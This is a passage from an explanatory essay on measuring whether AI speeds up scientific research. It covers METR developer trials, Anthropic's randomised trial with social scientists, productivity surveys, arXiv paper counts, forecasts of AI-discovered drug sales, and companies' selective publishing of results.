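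Taking 18% less time means working about 1.2 times as fast. Both later results are consistent with AI having no effect, but METR thinks they probably understate the gain because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of those who took part did not submit some of their tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

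Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide a real gain. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 10 hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. AI cuts the total by 16%, from 110 hours to 92. If the developer keeps the last task out of the trial, the trial shows no effect.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made participants less willing to give up AI. It concluded that the results were unreliable and began to redesign the experiment. This problem will get worse as AI improves, because people will be less willing to work without it. The trials also used AI from 2025, so they are weak evidence about current agents.

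*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft in early 2026. Savelieva estimates that engineers who adopted coding agents merged about 24% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) than they would have otherwise. The gain lasted throughout the four-month study. But engineers were not randomly assigned to use the agents, so the estimate depends on how well Savelieva predicted what adopters would have done without them. The number of merged pull requests also doesn't measure the value of each change, which may be very small.

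These studies would miss any loss of understanding that comes with working faster. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a randomised trial of 52 developers in which AI assistance lowered scores on a comprehension test, except when developers used it for explanations instead of handing over the work. A researcher who finishes a program faster but doesn't understand it may lose the saved time when the program produces a strange result.

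### Scientists with and without AI

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?*, published on 7 December 2026, reports the most relevant trial for science outside AI research. The trial began in March with quantitative social scientists in the United States and Canada. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (2026), the team recruited 1,208 and put the 248 who already used coding agents in a separate group. Anthropic randomly chose 400 of the others to receive two months of access to its coding agent, Claude Code, and compared them with a control group over six months.

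The scientists with access started 14% more empirical projects. They did not submit or post significantly more papers, and their work scored no better on quality.

This is good evidence that coding agents did not quickly raise the output of finished research, but weaker evidence about the long run. A social science project can easily take more than six months, so some of the extra projects may still become papers. Others may be ideas that were not worth pursuing until coding became easier. Many people in the control group also used AI, so the two groups were less different than they sound. 42% of those with access used it for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group.

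The trial also shows why random assignment matters. Scientists who had already adopted coding agents produced more research than those who had not, and an AI grader rated their work more highly. That comparison alone can't show that the agents caused the difference, because more productive scientists may have adopted them sooner. Early adopters had also had more time to learn to use the agents well, so the agents may still account for some of the difference.

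*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI feedback in a much larger experiment on 31,020 preprints, which are papers posted online before or without formal review. In 2024, the researchers chose half of the preprints at random and emailed their authors AI-generated comments on the papers. Over the next month, these authors posted 12.55% more revised versions than the other authors.

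The absolute effect was tiny, about one extra revision for every 200 papers, partly because the result includes authors who never opened the email. The other half received no email, so some of the extra revisions might have happened simply because the email reminded authors to revise. The effect was larger among early-career authors and those outside English-speaking countries, who may have fewer colleagues to ask for comments. Wang and colleagues measured how often authors revised their papers, so the result is evidence that AI can change what scientists do, but not that it helps them discover more.

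### What people say about their own productivity

Surveys give larger estimates than experiments. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 engineers, researchers and other technical workers how much AI helped them. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. Speed can increase more than value because AI makes some less valuable tasks quick enough to be worth doing. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, even if the chart matters little to the project.

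Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could see the work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had judged their own speed in the 2025 trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

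In the Google-led study *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly 7 hours a week and spending most of that time on more research. If they work 40 hours a week, the same work now takes about 33, which makes them about 1.2 times as fast. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a need to check AI's output. AI has helped less in the laboratory, as Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. The bottleneck formula would predict such a backlog, since faster reading and coding leave more ideas waiting for the same experiments.

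Usage logs avoid some of the problems of relying on scientists' memory. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. Scientists asked for clarification, checking or changes after about a third of requests, and did so more often when a request needed more expertise. A company can easily count these follow-ups, but they don't show whether the research was any good.

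### Papers

The number of papers is the easiest measure of science as a whole, and submissions to the preprint server arXiv have grown for years.

This growth in the number of papers does not show that science is moving faster. AI makes papers easier to write whether or not they contain anything new, and some of the growth would have happened without AI. Limits on submissions could also distort the count. If a server accepted only two papers a month from each author, a scientist with three good papers might hold one back, while a thousand new authors could each submit two weak ones. It would be better to follow a random sample of papers for several years and ask experts which results other scientists had confirmed and used.

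Another indicator is the share of papers that use AI. In its 2025 survey, LEAP asked experts and the public what share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine would be "AI-engaged" in 2030. The share was about 3% in 2022. The median expert expected about 30%, while a quarter of the experts expected 15% or less and another quarter expected at least 50%. The public's median was 21%.

This share measures how widely scientists use AI, not how much AI speeds up their research, and it may eventually stop tracking use as well. Some forecasters pointed out that the method relies on papers' abstracts, and that scientists may stop mentioning AI there once using it becomes as ordinary as using a computer. The share could then fall while use rises. Rules that require scientists to disclose their use of AI could instead raise the share.

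Neither measure shows which topics scientists study. Scientists who use AI tend to study a narrower range of topics, as Tech Times' *AI Tools Boost Scientists' Output but Narrow Their Focus, Nature Study Finds* (2026) also reports. Liao and colleagues found that scientists exploring new directions often ask AI to propose what to investigate. This could narrow research further if different models suggest similar ideas. But the effect may depend on the kind of AI, and even studies of AlphaFold alone have reached conflicting conclusions.

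### Drugs

Sales of new drugs are closer than papers to what people want from medical research. LEAP asked what share of the sales of recently approved drugs in the United States would come from drugs that AI had discovered:

| Year | Experts' median forecast |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.6% |
| 2030 | 5% |
| 2040 | 25% |

Superforecasters were more optimistic about 2040, with a median of 45%, while the public expected 15%.

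The low figures for this decade mainly reflect how long trials take. Even if everything goes to plan, rentosertib will not be approved until September 2030, and its phase III trial is in China, so it will probably add nothing to American sales that year. A forecaster could therefore be right about the 5% figure and still learn little about how quickly AI was finding new drugs in 2030.

Sales also depend heavily on a few very successful products. Suppose AI discovers one of 20 new drugs, and that drug earns $3 billion while the other 19 together earn $7 billion. AI then accounts for 30% of sales but only 5% of the drugs. A treatment for a rare disease could be a greater scientific achievement than a best-selling drug and hardly affect total sales.

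Forecasters also disagreed about what "AI-discovered" means. Chemists have for years used statistical programs to predict the properties of drugs, and a broad definition would include many of the drugs that resulted. As AI becomes a standard tool, the share of new drugs that count as AI-discovered could approach 100% even if the number of new drugs stayed the same.

### What companies choose to publish

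OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell the AI they are studying, and they decide which results to release. Selective publication can mislead even if every number is correct. Suppose a company tracks 20 measures of research, and 10 rise while 10 fall. If it publishes only those that rose, research will appear to have accelerated even though it may not have.

Chan and colleagues warn that the bias could also go the other way, because companies might understate their automation to avoid government intervention. Companies have also published unflattering results. Anthropic reported that its product had not led to more papers, and OpenAI reported how often people had to help its agents. Such results deserve more trust because the companies had less reason to want them.

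OpenAI set the deadline for its AI intern in advance, but then made the measurements and judged the result itself. It expects to have an automated researcher by March 2028. To make that claim easier to check, it could announce now which projects the system must complete, how often it must succeed, how much help people may give, and who outside the company will judge the results. OpenAI already supports a legal requirement for AI companies to publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself.
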